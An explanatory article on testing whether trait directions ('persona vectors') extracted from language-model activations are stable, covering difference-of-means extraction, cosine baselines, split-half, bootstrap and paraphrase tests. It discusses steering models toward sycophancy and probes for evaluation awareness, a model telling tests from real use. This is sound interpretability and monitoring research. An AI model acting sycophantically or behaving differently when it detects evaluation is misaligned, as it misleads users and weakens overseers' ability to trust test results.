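# Testing whether a trait direction extracted from a language model is stable

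## How a trait description becomes a direction, and what can change it

A trait direction is a vector that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity to represent a trait such as sycophancy, humour or impoliteness. They start with a brief description of the trait and have the model answer questions both with the trait and with its opposite. They then average the model's internal state over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector can be used to monitor a model, or to steer it by adding a multiple of the vector to its internal state while it writes. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 under the name "persona vectors", and other groups have since applied it to hundreds of traits.

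A second researcher who follows the recipe will phrase the trait description a little differently, ask other questions, and perhaps use another model to write them. These choices have nothing to do with the trait, so ideally they wouldn't change the direction. To find out how much they do change it, we first need to know which step of the recipe each choice affects.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

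A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here. Each layer computes an update, also using the lists of earlier tokens, and adds it to the list it received. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines it as each token's vector at a layer's output, which is the sum of the layer's input and the layer's own computation.

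An activation here means the residual stream at one token and one layer. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model that Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) examined in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, an activation has 3,584 entries. If we treat those entries as coordinates, every activation is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space, and a trait direction is an arrow in that space. The method assumes that a trait corresponds to a single straight arrow. There is evidence of this for many concepts, but Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), who computed hundreds of such arrows in *The Assistant Axis*, concede that the assumption is likely flawed for the model's default assistant character, the concept they care most about.

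### One trait through the pipeline

*Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026), a study of steered models that write and mark school answers, pairs sycophancy with its opposite, candour. The trait's name and a short description go to a generator model, the language model that writes the test material. Lu and colleagues print the full template they used for this step, with one slot for the name and one for the description. The generator model returns five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), 40 questions, and a scoring prompt for later use. In each pair, one system prompt tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it to show the opposite. For sycophancy, one of Wu and Henriksson's positive prompts tells the model to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy. The template requires questions that give the trait room to show without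 openly requesting it.

The target model, whose activations the researchers want to read, then answers the questions under both kinds of system prompt. A different model can write the questions and prompts. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote them and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was the target.

A model does not always show the trait it is asked to show, so a judge model scores each response, usually from 0 to 100, for how strongly it shows the trait. The obvious problem is that models sometimes refuse. When Geng and colleagues gave Qwen only the name of a trait, it produced too few usable responses at the harmful end of 18 out of 54 morally loaded scales. The judge also makes mistakes. Four human annotators checked responses that the judge had kept, and found that 79% showed the intended end of the scale, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite end. Some mislabelled examples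 therefore remain in the contrastive data, which consist of one set of responses that show the trait and one set that do not.

The researchers next run the surviving responses through the target model, read the residual stream at a chosen layer, and average it over all the tokens of each response. That leaves one vector per response. The last step is a difference of means:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x⁻)

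Here h(x) is the averaged activation for response x at the chosen layer, the first sum runs over the n₊ responses that show the trait, and the second over the n₋ that show its opposite. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the same formula in its audit of 53 traits. For example, if activations had two numbers instead of 3,584, and sycophantic responses averaged (5, 2) and candid ones (1, 5), the trait direction would be (4, −3).

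The amounts of data differ a good deal from one group to the next.

| Work | Target model | Material per trait | Filter on the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | 5 prompt pairs, 2,400 responses | keep the trait if at least ten pairs differ by 50 points or more |
| Wu and Henriksson | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b | 5 prompts for each end of the trait, 20 questions | at least 50 for the trait and for coherence |
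| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | 5 phrasings × 20 prompts, 100 responses | a minimum score for the trait and for coherence |
| Geng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 scenarios × 5 characters × 3 samples, 150 responses for each end | above 70 or below 30 |
| *Neural Transparency* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5 prompt pairs, 400 responses | above 50 or below 50 |

Most groups read activations from a layer near the middle of the model. Some change more of the method. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), for example, replaced the generated responses with 200 ready-made sentence pairs per trait and read activations only at the last token of each sentence.

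### Comparing two directions

The standard measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a rerun of the invented example gives (3, −4) where the first run gave (4, −3). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling the second vector to (6, −8) leaves the cosine at 0.96 because the measure ignores length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) prefers it to measures of distance for this reason.

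Whether the similarity between two directions for one trait counts as high depends on how similar the directions for different traits are. Geng and colleagues computed several directions for each trait, each from a different pair of fictional characters that the model had to play. Directions for the same trait had a median similarity of 0.595, against 0.003 for randomly chosen directions of different traits. (These are Pearson correlations across the vector's entries, which in their data are almost identical to cosines.) But the 0.003 is the middle of a spread of positive and negative values, so the directions for two different traits can still be well away from perpendicular. The spread can be roughly estimated, though the paper does not do so, from its report that the 385 final directions vary as if they filled only about five dimensions (a "participation ratio" of 5.16). If those directions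 had equal lengths and averaged to zero, the typical cosine between two traits would be about √(1/5.16), or 0.44, in either the positive or negative direction. The final directions are less noisy than those from single character pairs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a same-trait similarity of about 0.6 is less impressive when compared with 0.44 than with zero.

### Five places where the result can change

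The steps of the pipeline leave five openings for variation that has nothing to do with the trait.

| What varies | Where it enters | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | the description slot in the generator's template | reword it, keep the generator model |
| Generator model | the writing of prompts, questions and scoring prompt | keep the description, switch the writer |
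| Prompt set | the particular prompts and questions | keep description and generator, draw new prompts |
| Sampled examples | the target model's responses, and which of them pass the judge | keep the prompts, draw new responses or another subset |
| Layer | the point at which researchers read the residual stream | keep the responses, read elsewhere |

The wording of the trait description affects more steps than its place in the table suggests. In Lu and colleagues' template, the generator model uses the description to write the system prompts and the questions, and to restate the trait "in your own words" for the judge. Changing one adjective can therefore alter both the responses and the standard for keeping them. A model may also help write the description, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when Lu and colleagues went back and forth with it to draft theirs.

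The first four sources are also nested. A reworded description yields new prompts, and new prompts yield new responses, so a cosine of, say, 0.8 between the vectors from two wordings reflects the randomness in all the later steps as well as the change in wording. Before attributing the difference to the wording, a researcher needs to know the cosine between two runs of the pipeline with the same wording. The effect of the layer is easier to isolate because a single pass over the same responses gives activations at every layer. Wu and Henriksson compute their vectors at all layers and then pick one.

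The judge could count as a sixth source, although its cut-off seems to matter little in the one careful check among these papers. Geng and colleagues tightened their cut-off from 30/70 to 10/90, and the new pattern of similarities among 112 traits correlated at 0.978 with the original. They could only narrow a pool that had already passed the first filter, so the check does not cover a looser cut-off or a different judge.

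### Stability, validity and usefulness

A direction is stable if it recurs when someone repeats the extraction with different incidental choices. It is valid if it represents the trait it is named after, rather than something that happened to accompany the trait in the data. It is useful if it works for its intended purpose, such as making the model more sycophantic when added to the activations.

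Evidence that a trait vector is useful doesn't show that its direction is stable. *PERSONA* (2026) includes a test in which different generator models write the prompts, and infers from the resulting scores on a personality benchmark that the method is robust to the choice of generator. Those scores are evidence of usefulness, but two vectors could earn the same score and still point in rather different directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions at successive stages of a model's training and found that the earliest could still steer the finished model, although its cosine with the final direction was only about 0.3. An extracted vector can also fail in use. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), some vectors produced incoherent text or hardly any of the trait.

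A direction can be stable without being a valid measure of the trait. Suppose each sycophantic response differs from its candid partner by a trait part t that is the same in every pair, an unwanted part c that is also the same in every pair, perhaps because the sycophantic answers are longer, and noise that varies between pairs. Averaging the differences shrinks the noise and leaves t + c. With enough pairs, the cosine between the vectors from two separate halves of the data approaches 1. But if t and c are perpendicular, the cosine between the averaged vector and t is |t| / √(|t|² + |c|²). If c is twice as long as t, this is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and more data will not improve it.

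Contrast pairs that differ in more than the intended trait are easy to find. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates "formality" with a request for a professional email about quarterly results and a request to text a friend about the quarter. The medium and the audience change along with the formality, and if every pair is built like that, resampling the pairs will not remove those differences. Topic, style and length can enter a difference of means in the same way, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), and some imbalance may remain even after researchers try to balance them. To reduce such imbalances, *Persona Non Grata* uses sentence pairs matched in length, topic and syntax.

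One common way to extract a sycophancy direction is to force the model to give either the answer that agrees with the user or the one that does not, and compare the two cases. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out that the resulting direction may mix sycophancy with the representation of the forced answer. It proposes holding the answer fixed and comparing prompts with and without the user's stated belief. This removes the answer from the contrast but leaves the presence of an opinion in the prompt, which is arguably not yet sycophancy.

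The best measured case of a direction that recurs almost perfectly concerns evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use. For *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as normal use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put them around identical task text. Two difference-of-means directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two from different pairs had a cosine of 0.3749, or an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. A researcher who used one pair of framings and many tasks would have found a very stable direction that mostly reflected the framing. The work is a single-author preprint, and the spread depends on which framings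 Noël chose to write, but it is still a strong warning against treating agreement across tasks as evidence of stability across framings.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a classifier that learned to detect the format of a prompt rather than whether it was an evaluation. Devbunova trained a logistic regression, a method closely related to the difference of means, on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests of similar length. She then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations. This error rate was very stable, between 94.3% and 94.6% at each of the five layers for which the paper gives figures. Training on data that crossed format with context reduced it to 7.2%, but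 both kinds of "ordinary" prompt in that data came from the same collection, so the new classifier may have learned to recognise the collection.

Showing that a direction measures the trait it is named after requires evidence from outside the extraction. Geng and colleagues took quoted lines from 256 fictional characters who had played no part in building the directions and measured how the model's activations on those lines compared with each of the 385 trait directions. They then compared each character's resulting profile with volunteers' ratings of the same character. The median correlation was 0.328, and the correlation was positive for 94.9% of the characters, so the directions capture the traits they are named after, but only moderately. For Little John, the directions picked up his blunt way of talking and scored him as cold and self-interested, although the volunteers saw him as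 a warm companion.

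## Split-half and bootstrap tests: how much is sampling noise

The choice of examples is the first of the five sources of variation to measure, because its noise is present in every other comparison. Researchers can estimate this noise with two tests that need only the saved activations, so they don't have to run the model again. In a split-half test, they compute a direction from each half of the data and compare the two. In a bootstrap test, they resample the data with replacement, recompute the direction and compare it with the original.

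### The two procedures

Both tests treat the data as pairs of responses, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, usually to the same question. A pair's activation difference is the first response's activation minus the second's, and the trait direction is the average of these differences over all pairs.

To run a split-half test:

1. Group the pairs by system prompt and question.
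2. Assign whole groups at random to two halves of equal size.
3. Compute a direction in each half, using only the responses in that half.
4. Take the cosine similarity of the two directions.
5. Repeat with at least 50 random splits and average the results. The average is the split-half cosine, R.
6. Compute 2R/(1 + R) and its square root, which translate R into statements about the full sample.

Step 3 also applies to the opposite responses. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses*, a 2026 paper on gene editing, runs the test over 50 random splits but measures the shift in both halves from the same average of control cells. Any error in that average affects both halves and raises the cosine. The paper uses the result only to check sampling precision, and tests reproducibility by checking whether separate guide molecules aimed at the same gene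 agree.

To run a bootstrap test:

1. Compute the direction from the full sample.
2. Draw as many groups as the dataset contains, with replacement. Some groups will appear two or three times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Compute a direction from the resampled data.
4. Take its cosine similarity with the full-sample direction.
5. Repeat at least 100 times and report the median along with the lowest few percent.

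*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) uses 100 resamples in this way for directions that represent chemical properties in a model of molecules. The median cosine was close to 1 for nearly all properties. According to the paper, a high cosine doesn't rule out confounds.

### The cosine to expect

A short derivation gives the split-half cosine that a dataset should produce. Write the activation difference of one pair as

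d = μ + ε

where μ is the true mean, meaning the average that the same pipeline would give with unlimited pairs, and ε is the pair's own deviation from it. The noise ratio k compares the two. It is the total variance of the differences, summed over all entries of the vector, divided by the squared length of μ:

k = E|ε|² / |μ|²

To get a feel for k, consider how well a single pair points in the true direction. The cosine is roughly 1/√(1 + k), or 0.5 for k = 3 and 0.25 for k = 15. (Directional agreement, the average cosine between single pairs and their mean, is therefore another view of the same noise; its link to steering comes up later.)

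Averaging n pairs leaves μ as it is and divides the expected squared length of the noise by n. The direction from one half therefore has a squared length of about |μ|²(1 + k/n). When we multiply the directions from the two halves entry by entry and add up the products, the true part contributes |μ|². The terms that involve noise add up to almost nothing, provided that the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other and is spread over many dimensions. Dividing the product by the two lengths gives

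R = 1 / (1 + k/n)

The full sample has 2n pairs, so the expected cosine between directions from two full samples would be 1/(1 + k/(2n)). We don't know k, but we can calculate k/n = (1 − R)/R from R, and substituting this gives 2R/(1 + R). This is the Spearman-Brown correction, which psychologists use to estimate the reliability of a whole test from its two halves. The expected cosine between the full-sample direction and the true one is the square root, √(2R/(1 + R)), because only one of the two vectors contains noise.

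The values of k in this table are invented, and the cosines follow from the formulas.

| Noise ratio k | Pairs per half, n | Split-half cosine R | Two full samples, 2R/(1 + R) | Full sample and true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

When the directions from two halves of 20 pairs have a cosine of 0.40, the direction from all 20 has an expected cosine of 0.76 with the true one. The halves agree less with each other because each has only ten pairs and both are noisy. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) contains an example of the same effect. It compares rankings of survey questions from two random halves of the human respondents. For the measure based on ideology, the halves correlated at only 0.35, while a language model's predictions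 correlated with a half at 0.47. The model's correlation could be higher because its predictions contain no sampling noise. By the square-root rule, a perfect prediction could have reached about √0.35, or 0.59.

The square-root rule comes from classical test theory, the statistics of exams and questionnaires. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes this origin and uses the rule to estimate the highest correlation a model could reach with human ratings. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derive the same expressions for repeated brain recordings, where trials replace pairs and moments in time replace vector entries.

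They also describe a method that doesn't require splitting the data and can be applied to trait directions. It uses the total variance s² of the N activation differences and the squared length |m|² of their average. Noise increases |m|² by about s²/N, so k is roughly s²/(|m|² − s²/N). In brain recordings, this method puts the ceiling too low when the reproducible signal varies from trial to trial, as it does between people. For a trait direction, the corresponding variation is between prompts, and it is usually right to count this as noise because the trait is supposed to be the same whichever prompt elicited it.

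### Two assumptions

The derivation needs the pairs to be independent and the noise to be spread over many dimensions.

The 1/n law is well supported. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study directions that separate examples of a concept, such as "striped", from random examples. They prove that the total variance of such a direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, for the difference of means and for several trained classifiers. Their experiments with images, tables, text and multimodal data fit this rule. However, their analysis varies only the random examples and keeps the concept examples fixed. The direction therefore converges to one that depends on those particular concept examples, and collecting more random examples can't correct a poor choice of them.

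The second assumption matters because unrelated noise cancels in a dot product only when it is spread over many entries. Two pure-noise directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√D, where D is the effective number of dimensions that the noise fills (the participation ratio from the first section). That is ±0.03 for D = 1,000 but ±0.45 for D = 5, so with D = 5 a split-half cosine of 0.4 could easily come from data that contain no trait. Averaging over many splits removes the variation that comes from how the data were split, but not from which examples were sampled. A researcher can check the assumption by computing D from the activation differences after subtracting their mean.

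### Why 0.71 can mean nothing

If the model doesn't represent the trait, then μ = 0 and the activation differences are pure noise. No pair appears in both halves, so the split-half cosine is close to 0, as it should be. The bootstrap cosine is far from 0.

To see why, treat the N differences as arrows of equal length, all perpendicular to one another. The full-sample direction gives each arrow a weight of 1. A resample gives each arrow a weight equal to the number of times it came up, which is 0, 1, 2 or occasionally more. These weights average 1, and their squares average about 2. The cosine between the two directions is then

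N / (√N · √(2N)) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

Two separate resamples have a cosine of about N/2N = 0.5 with each other. Both figures arise only because the resamples reuse the same noise. More data would not lower them, and they don't depend on the number of dimensions as long as that number is large.

With some signal in the data, the same reasoning gives a bootstrap cosine of

B = √((1 + k/N) / (1 + 2k/N))

For k = 15 and N = 20, the bootstrap cosine is 0.84, while the full-sample direction has a cosine of only 0.76 with the true direction. The bootstrap cosine is always higher. With 200 pairs the gap nearly disappears (0.967 against 0.964), so the near-perfect figures in *Molecules Meet Language* do show that sampling noise is small. To estimate the cosine with the true direction from a bootstrap cosine B, the formula can be rearranged to give √(2 − 1/B²).

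| Bootstrap cosine B | Implied cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 |

A bootstrap cosine of 0.8 makes the direction look more stable than it is, as the rest of its row in the table shows. The conversion is also very sensitive near the bottom of the range, where a change in the bootstrap cosine from 0.71 to 0.75 moves the converted value from 0 to 0.47. For a small dataset, the split-half cosine is therefore the better headline figure. The bootstrap is still useful for putting error bars on other quantities, such as the projection of a new response onto the direction.

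### Resampling whole prompts and questions

Hundreds of generated responses are not hundreds of independent examples, because responses to the same system prompt share its peculiarities and answers to the same question share its topic. If a researcher splits individual responses at random, every prompt and question ends up in both halves, and the test result includes their peculiarities as if they were part of the trait.

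An invented example shows how much this can matter. It has 10 pairs of system prompts with 20 response pairs each, or 200 response pairs in all. The squared length of the true direction is 1, the variance between prompts is 5, and the variance between responses to the same prompt is 10.

- If we split the responses, each half has 100 of them, from the same 10 prompts. The prompts' peculiarities average out to a squared length of 5/10 = 0.5, which is common to both halves, and the response noise is 10/100 = 0.1. The cosine is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.94.
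- If we split the prompts, each half has five prompts that the other lacks. The noise is 5/5 + 10/100 = 1.1, and the cosine is 1/(1 + 1.1) = 0.48.

Both figures come from the same data. Fresh responses to these 10 prompts would give nearly the same direction (0.94), but two sets of five prompts give directions that are not very similar (0.48). In a more extreme published case, Noël's evaluation-awareness directions were stable across tasks but not across framings.

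Many trait pipelines ask the model every question under every system prompt. A split-half test can keep the two halves from sharing prompts or questions by using half of the prompts with half of the questions in one, and the remaining prompts with the remaining questions in the other. This excludes responses that combine a prompt from one half with a question from the other, so each half has only a quarter of the responses, and the Spearman-Brown correction slightly understates the stability of the full sample. The corresponding bootstrap draws prompts and questions separately, each with replacement, and keeps the responses for every combination drawn. With only five prompt pairs, which is common, either test gives a rough answer at best.

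Researchers in related fields already keep such groups together. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave language models 180 versions of each of 768 patient descriptions. When they tested difference-of-means directions on held-out data, they kept all versions of a patient on the same side of the split. Geng and colleagues divided the human ratings used in their comparison of people and models into two halves, keeping each of the 3,382,455 survey sessions whole. The data don't identify people across sessions, though, so someone who took the survey twice could be in both halves.

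Their results also show that a summary can be much more stable than its parts. The full pattern of relations among 385 traits correlated at 0.998 between the halves, while the ratings profile of a single trait correlated at 0.865 on average. So a stable pattern of relations among traits doesn't show that each trait direction is stable.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), the groups are users. The paper fits a direction for the preferences of a whole population, using comparisons made by 941 people. Fits with different random seeds had a cosine of 0.9999, and fits to different splits of the data had a cosine of 0.865. The cosine fell to 0.372 between directions fitted to two halves with no users in common, although the two directions scored new comparisons almost alike. Part of the drop is due to each half having fewer users, but the Spearman-Brown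 correction raises 0.372 only to 0.54, still far below 0.865. The correction is approximate here because the direction comes from training rather than from a difference of means. The remaining gap is probably due to the fits to different splits still having users in common.

### Three baselines

Researchers usually judge a cosine by comparing it with the cosine of two random vectors. In d dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5-7B, so a cosine of 0.1 is about six standard deviations from zero. This baseline is very easy to exceed because real activations vary more in some directions than in others.

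Two directions that both lie mostly in the few dimensions where activations vary most can easily have a cosine of 0.3 without having much to do with each other. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) computed an anti-sycophancy direction from 128 pairs in Qwen3-14B and compared it with 320 random directions from the whole space. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014. When they drew 320 random directions from only the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most, the standard deviation rose to 0.338. This implies that about 91% of the anti-sycophancy direction's squared length lies in those eight dimensions (8 × 0.338² ≈ 0.91), though the paper doesn't calculate this figure.

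Shuffled labels make a stricter baseline. The researcher swaps the trait response and its opposite in a random selection of pairs, which reverses the sign of their differences, and recomputes the direction. The shuffled direction can still align closely with the real one. Luo and colleagues found that the cosines between them had a standard deviation of 0.577. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and one in twenty was above 0.87.

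This happens because every pair's difference contains the shared part μ, and random signs rarely cancel it exactly. The remainder shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, but so does the noise, so their ratio stays the same and adding pairs doesn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues estimate the spread by dividing the typical component of a single difference along the mean direction by the typical length of a difference. This gave 0.606 for their main case, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of data, model and layer, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

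If the noise is spread over many dimensions, the estimate equals 1/√(1 + k), where k is the noise ratio from the derivation above. A value of 0.606 would then mean a noise ratio of about 1.7, so the shuffled directions resemble the real one in this case because the signal is strong. A shuffled direction with a cosine of 0.8 would therefore be evidence of a strong signal, not evidence that the real direction is noise.

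Two changes make the shuffle more useful. One is to reverse exactly half of the pairs, which cancels the shared part completely. Luo and colleagues did this in a later experiment by reversing eight pairs in every block of 16. The other is to repeat the split-half test on shuffled data many times and count how often the cosine is at least as high as the real R. The shuffled cosines should centre on zero, but their spread depends on the dataset, so it is better to measure it than to assume it is small.

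The most informative baseline is a set of directions for other traits, extracted with the same pipeline and number of pairs. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computes vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B by subtracting the average activation for 100 unrelated words. The cosines between different concepts' vectors have a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. For random vectors in the same 5,376 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.014. The observed spread is 20 times as wide, about what random vectors would show in 13 dimensions.

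The average was near zero in that case, but it isn't always. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) builds each concept vector from 48 examples that show the concept and 48 that don't, and all concepts in a genre (such as text) share the same 48 negative examples. The median cosine between different concepts in a genre was 0.73. The geometry of shared negatives is enough to produce high cosines like this. Suppose the averages for concept A, concept B and the negatives form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the negatives to A and to B are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, even though A and B are no closer to each other than to the negatives. If the negatives are further away, the cosine is higher.

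Trait pipelines usually give each trait its own opposite, which avoids this problem. The trait directions can still share a component, for instance if every trait prompt asks for bad behaviour and every opposite prompt asks for good behaviour. This would raise the split-half cosine of every trait. One can detect it by comparing R with the cosine between a direction extracted from half of this trait's data and one extracted from half of another trait's data. If R is 0.87 and the cosines between traits are around 0.7, most of the stability comes from the shared component.

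The researcher can then subtract the average direction over all traits, computed separately in each half, and repeat the test on the remainder. In an invented example with k = 15 and 100 pairs per half, the shared component makes up 73% of the squared length of the true direction. Subtracting it leaves 27% of the squared length but the same amount of noise, so R drops from 0.87 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.15) = 0.64.

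The same check would help interpret *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which computes difference-of-means vectors for several kinds of prompt cue. At a common layer, the average cosine similarity between vectors for different cues was 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in three models. This similarity could reflect a general representation of faithful reasoning, or something that any vector from the same pipeline would contain.

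### How many pairs are enough

Joschka Braun ran the most extensive published convergence test for his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. He used 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each dataset about one behaviour. In one question, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, and taking the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted. He appended the letter of one answer or the other to each question and recorded Llama 2-7B-Chat's layer 13 activation at that letter.

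For each dataset, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, with 25 trials at each size, and measured the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most datasets the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, though some converged much more slowly. He concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most behaviours, and used 250 in the rest of his experiments.

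The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so part of the noise is common to both sides of the comparison, as it is in a bootstrap. A derivation like the earlier ones gives the expected cosine between n pairs and a reference of N pairs that includes them:

√((1 + k/N) / (1 + k/n))

For k = 15, n = 100 and N = 500, this is 0.95. With a reference from 500 separate pairs, it would be 1/√((1 + k/N)(1 + k/n)), or 0.92. Comparing the 100 pairs with another 100 would give the split-half figure of 0.87. All three numbers describe the same data, so a convergence curve is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the reference. With no signal at all, the curve would climb from 0.17 at 15 pairs to 0.55 at 150, because the subset makes up a growing share of the reference.

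The overlap doesn't overturn Braun's conclusion. His figures are far above the pure-noise curve, and we can use the formula to estimate how much noise they contain. A dataset that reaches exactly 0.95 at 150 pairs has a noise ratio of about 24. Its direction would have an expected cosine with the dataset's true mean of about 0.95 with Braun's usual 250 pairs, but only about 0.54 with 10 pairs. Datasets that score above 0.95 at 150 pairs would give directions closer to their true means at 250 pairs.

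Braun's recommendation doesn't apply directly to pipelines that start from a trait description. His 150 pairs are 150 different questions, all in one prompt format (other formats gave noticeably different directions). A persona-vector dataset may contain hundreds of responses but use only five pairs of system prompts. The sample size for noise from the prompts is then five, however many responses the model generates.

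## Rewording the trait description

Most trait pipelines start from a single written description of the trait. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used one short definition for each of 20 traits, which GPT-5 turned into prompts, questions and a scoring rubric. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have reworded only the description and reported cosines to show how much the direction changes, although a small test in a blog post or code repository could easily have gone unnoticed.

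The closest published results come from changing other parts of the pipeline. Noël varied how a prompt was framed, Moskvoretskii and colleagues varied the kind of text that showed the trait, and *PERSONA* varied the generator model. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which computes directions from short stories, does change some wording. When it masked words typical of the concept, the new direction in Qwen3-8B had a cosine with the original of 0.96 for self-preservation and 0.91 for universalism, compared with 0.99 and 1.00 when it masked random words. Those directions don't depend much on particular words. But the rest of each story stayed the same, whereas a reworded description leads the generator model to write entirely new material.

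### The test and its control

A paraphrase test could run as follows:

1. Write four paraphrases of the original description and check that they mean the same thing (the end of this section explains how).
2. Run the whole pipeline three times on each of the five wordings, with new prompts, questions and responses every time.
3. Keep the template, generator model, target model, judge model, cut-off, layer and number of responses the same throughout.
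4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair among the 15 directions.
5. Average the 15 pairs of runs that share a wording, and separately the 90 pairs that don't.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the original persona-vector pipeline as sampling ten responses for each combination of system prompt and question. With five pairs of system prompts and 20 extraction questions, one run requires 2,000 responses and the whole test requires 30,000.

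The pairs that share a wording are the control. A generator model samples its output, so it writes different prompts each time it receives the same description, and different prompts give a somewhat different direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* warns that an exact rerun of its pipeline may give different data because the code did not fix all the random seeds. The control would still be necessary with fixed seeds, because a fixed seed reproduces the output only if the input is identical. A paraphrase is a different input, so it would get new prompts even if the generator model interpreted it in exactly the same way.

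The control must regenerate the prompts as well as the responses, because the near-perfect agreement Noël found within one framing did not carry over to other framings. It should also report the cosines between the extracted directions. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) repeated its extraction with three seeds and found that the steering effect varied little (a standard deviation of at most 0.082), but this does not show how similar the directions were.

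*Representational Control* uses a simpler pipeline that would greatly reduce the compute the test needs. It inserts the trait's two poles into five fixed templates, asks the same 12 questions for every trait, takes the model's single most likely response, and uses no judge. The same description should then give the same direction each time, apart from small numerical differences, so reruns should add little noise. However, the test would cover only the wording's direct effect on the target model and miss any effect on what a generator model writes or a judge accepts.

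The trait description also shapes the judge's rubric, so a paraphrase may change which responses pass the filter. A researcher can isolate this effect by rescoring the saved responses from all 15 runs with one common rubric and recomputing the directions. If the cosine similarities between directions from different wordings rise, differences between the rubrics explain part of the original difference between those directions.

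### The noise-corrected cosine

We can now derive how to remove the rerun noise from the comparison. Write the direction from wording p in run r as

v = s + wₚ + eₚᵣ

where s is the part that all wordings share, wₚ is the effect of this particular wording, and eₚᵣ is the effect of this particular run. Let S, W and E be the average squared lengths of the three parts. Under the assumptions of the split-half derivation, the dot products between different effects roughly cancel.

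Two runs with the same wording share s and wₚ. Two runs with different wordings share only s. Their expected cosines are therefore

same wording: (S + W) / (S + W + E)

different wordings: S / (S + W + E)

If we divide the cosine for different wordings by the cosine for the same wording, E cancels and leaves S/(S + W). This noise-corrected cosine estimates how similar the directions from two wordings would be if we averaged each over unlimited reruns.

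Suppose directions from reruns have a cosine similarity of 0.90 and directions from paraphrases have one of 0.72. The noise-corrected cosine is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80, so the wording effect alone corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, compared with 44 degrees for the raw cosine. If the total squared length is 1, the shared part S is 0.72, the wording part W is 0.18 and the rerun noise E is 0.10. Wording therefore accounts for 0.18 of the 0.28 gap between the paraphrase cosine and 1, and rerun noise accounts for the rest.

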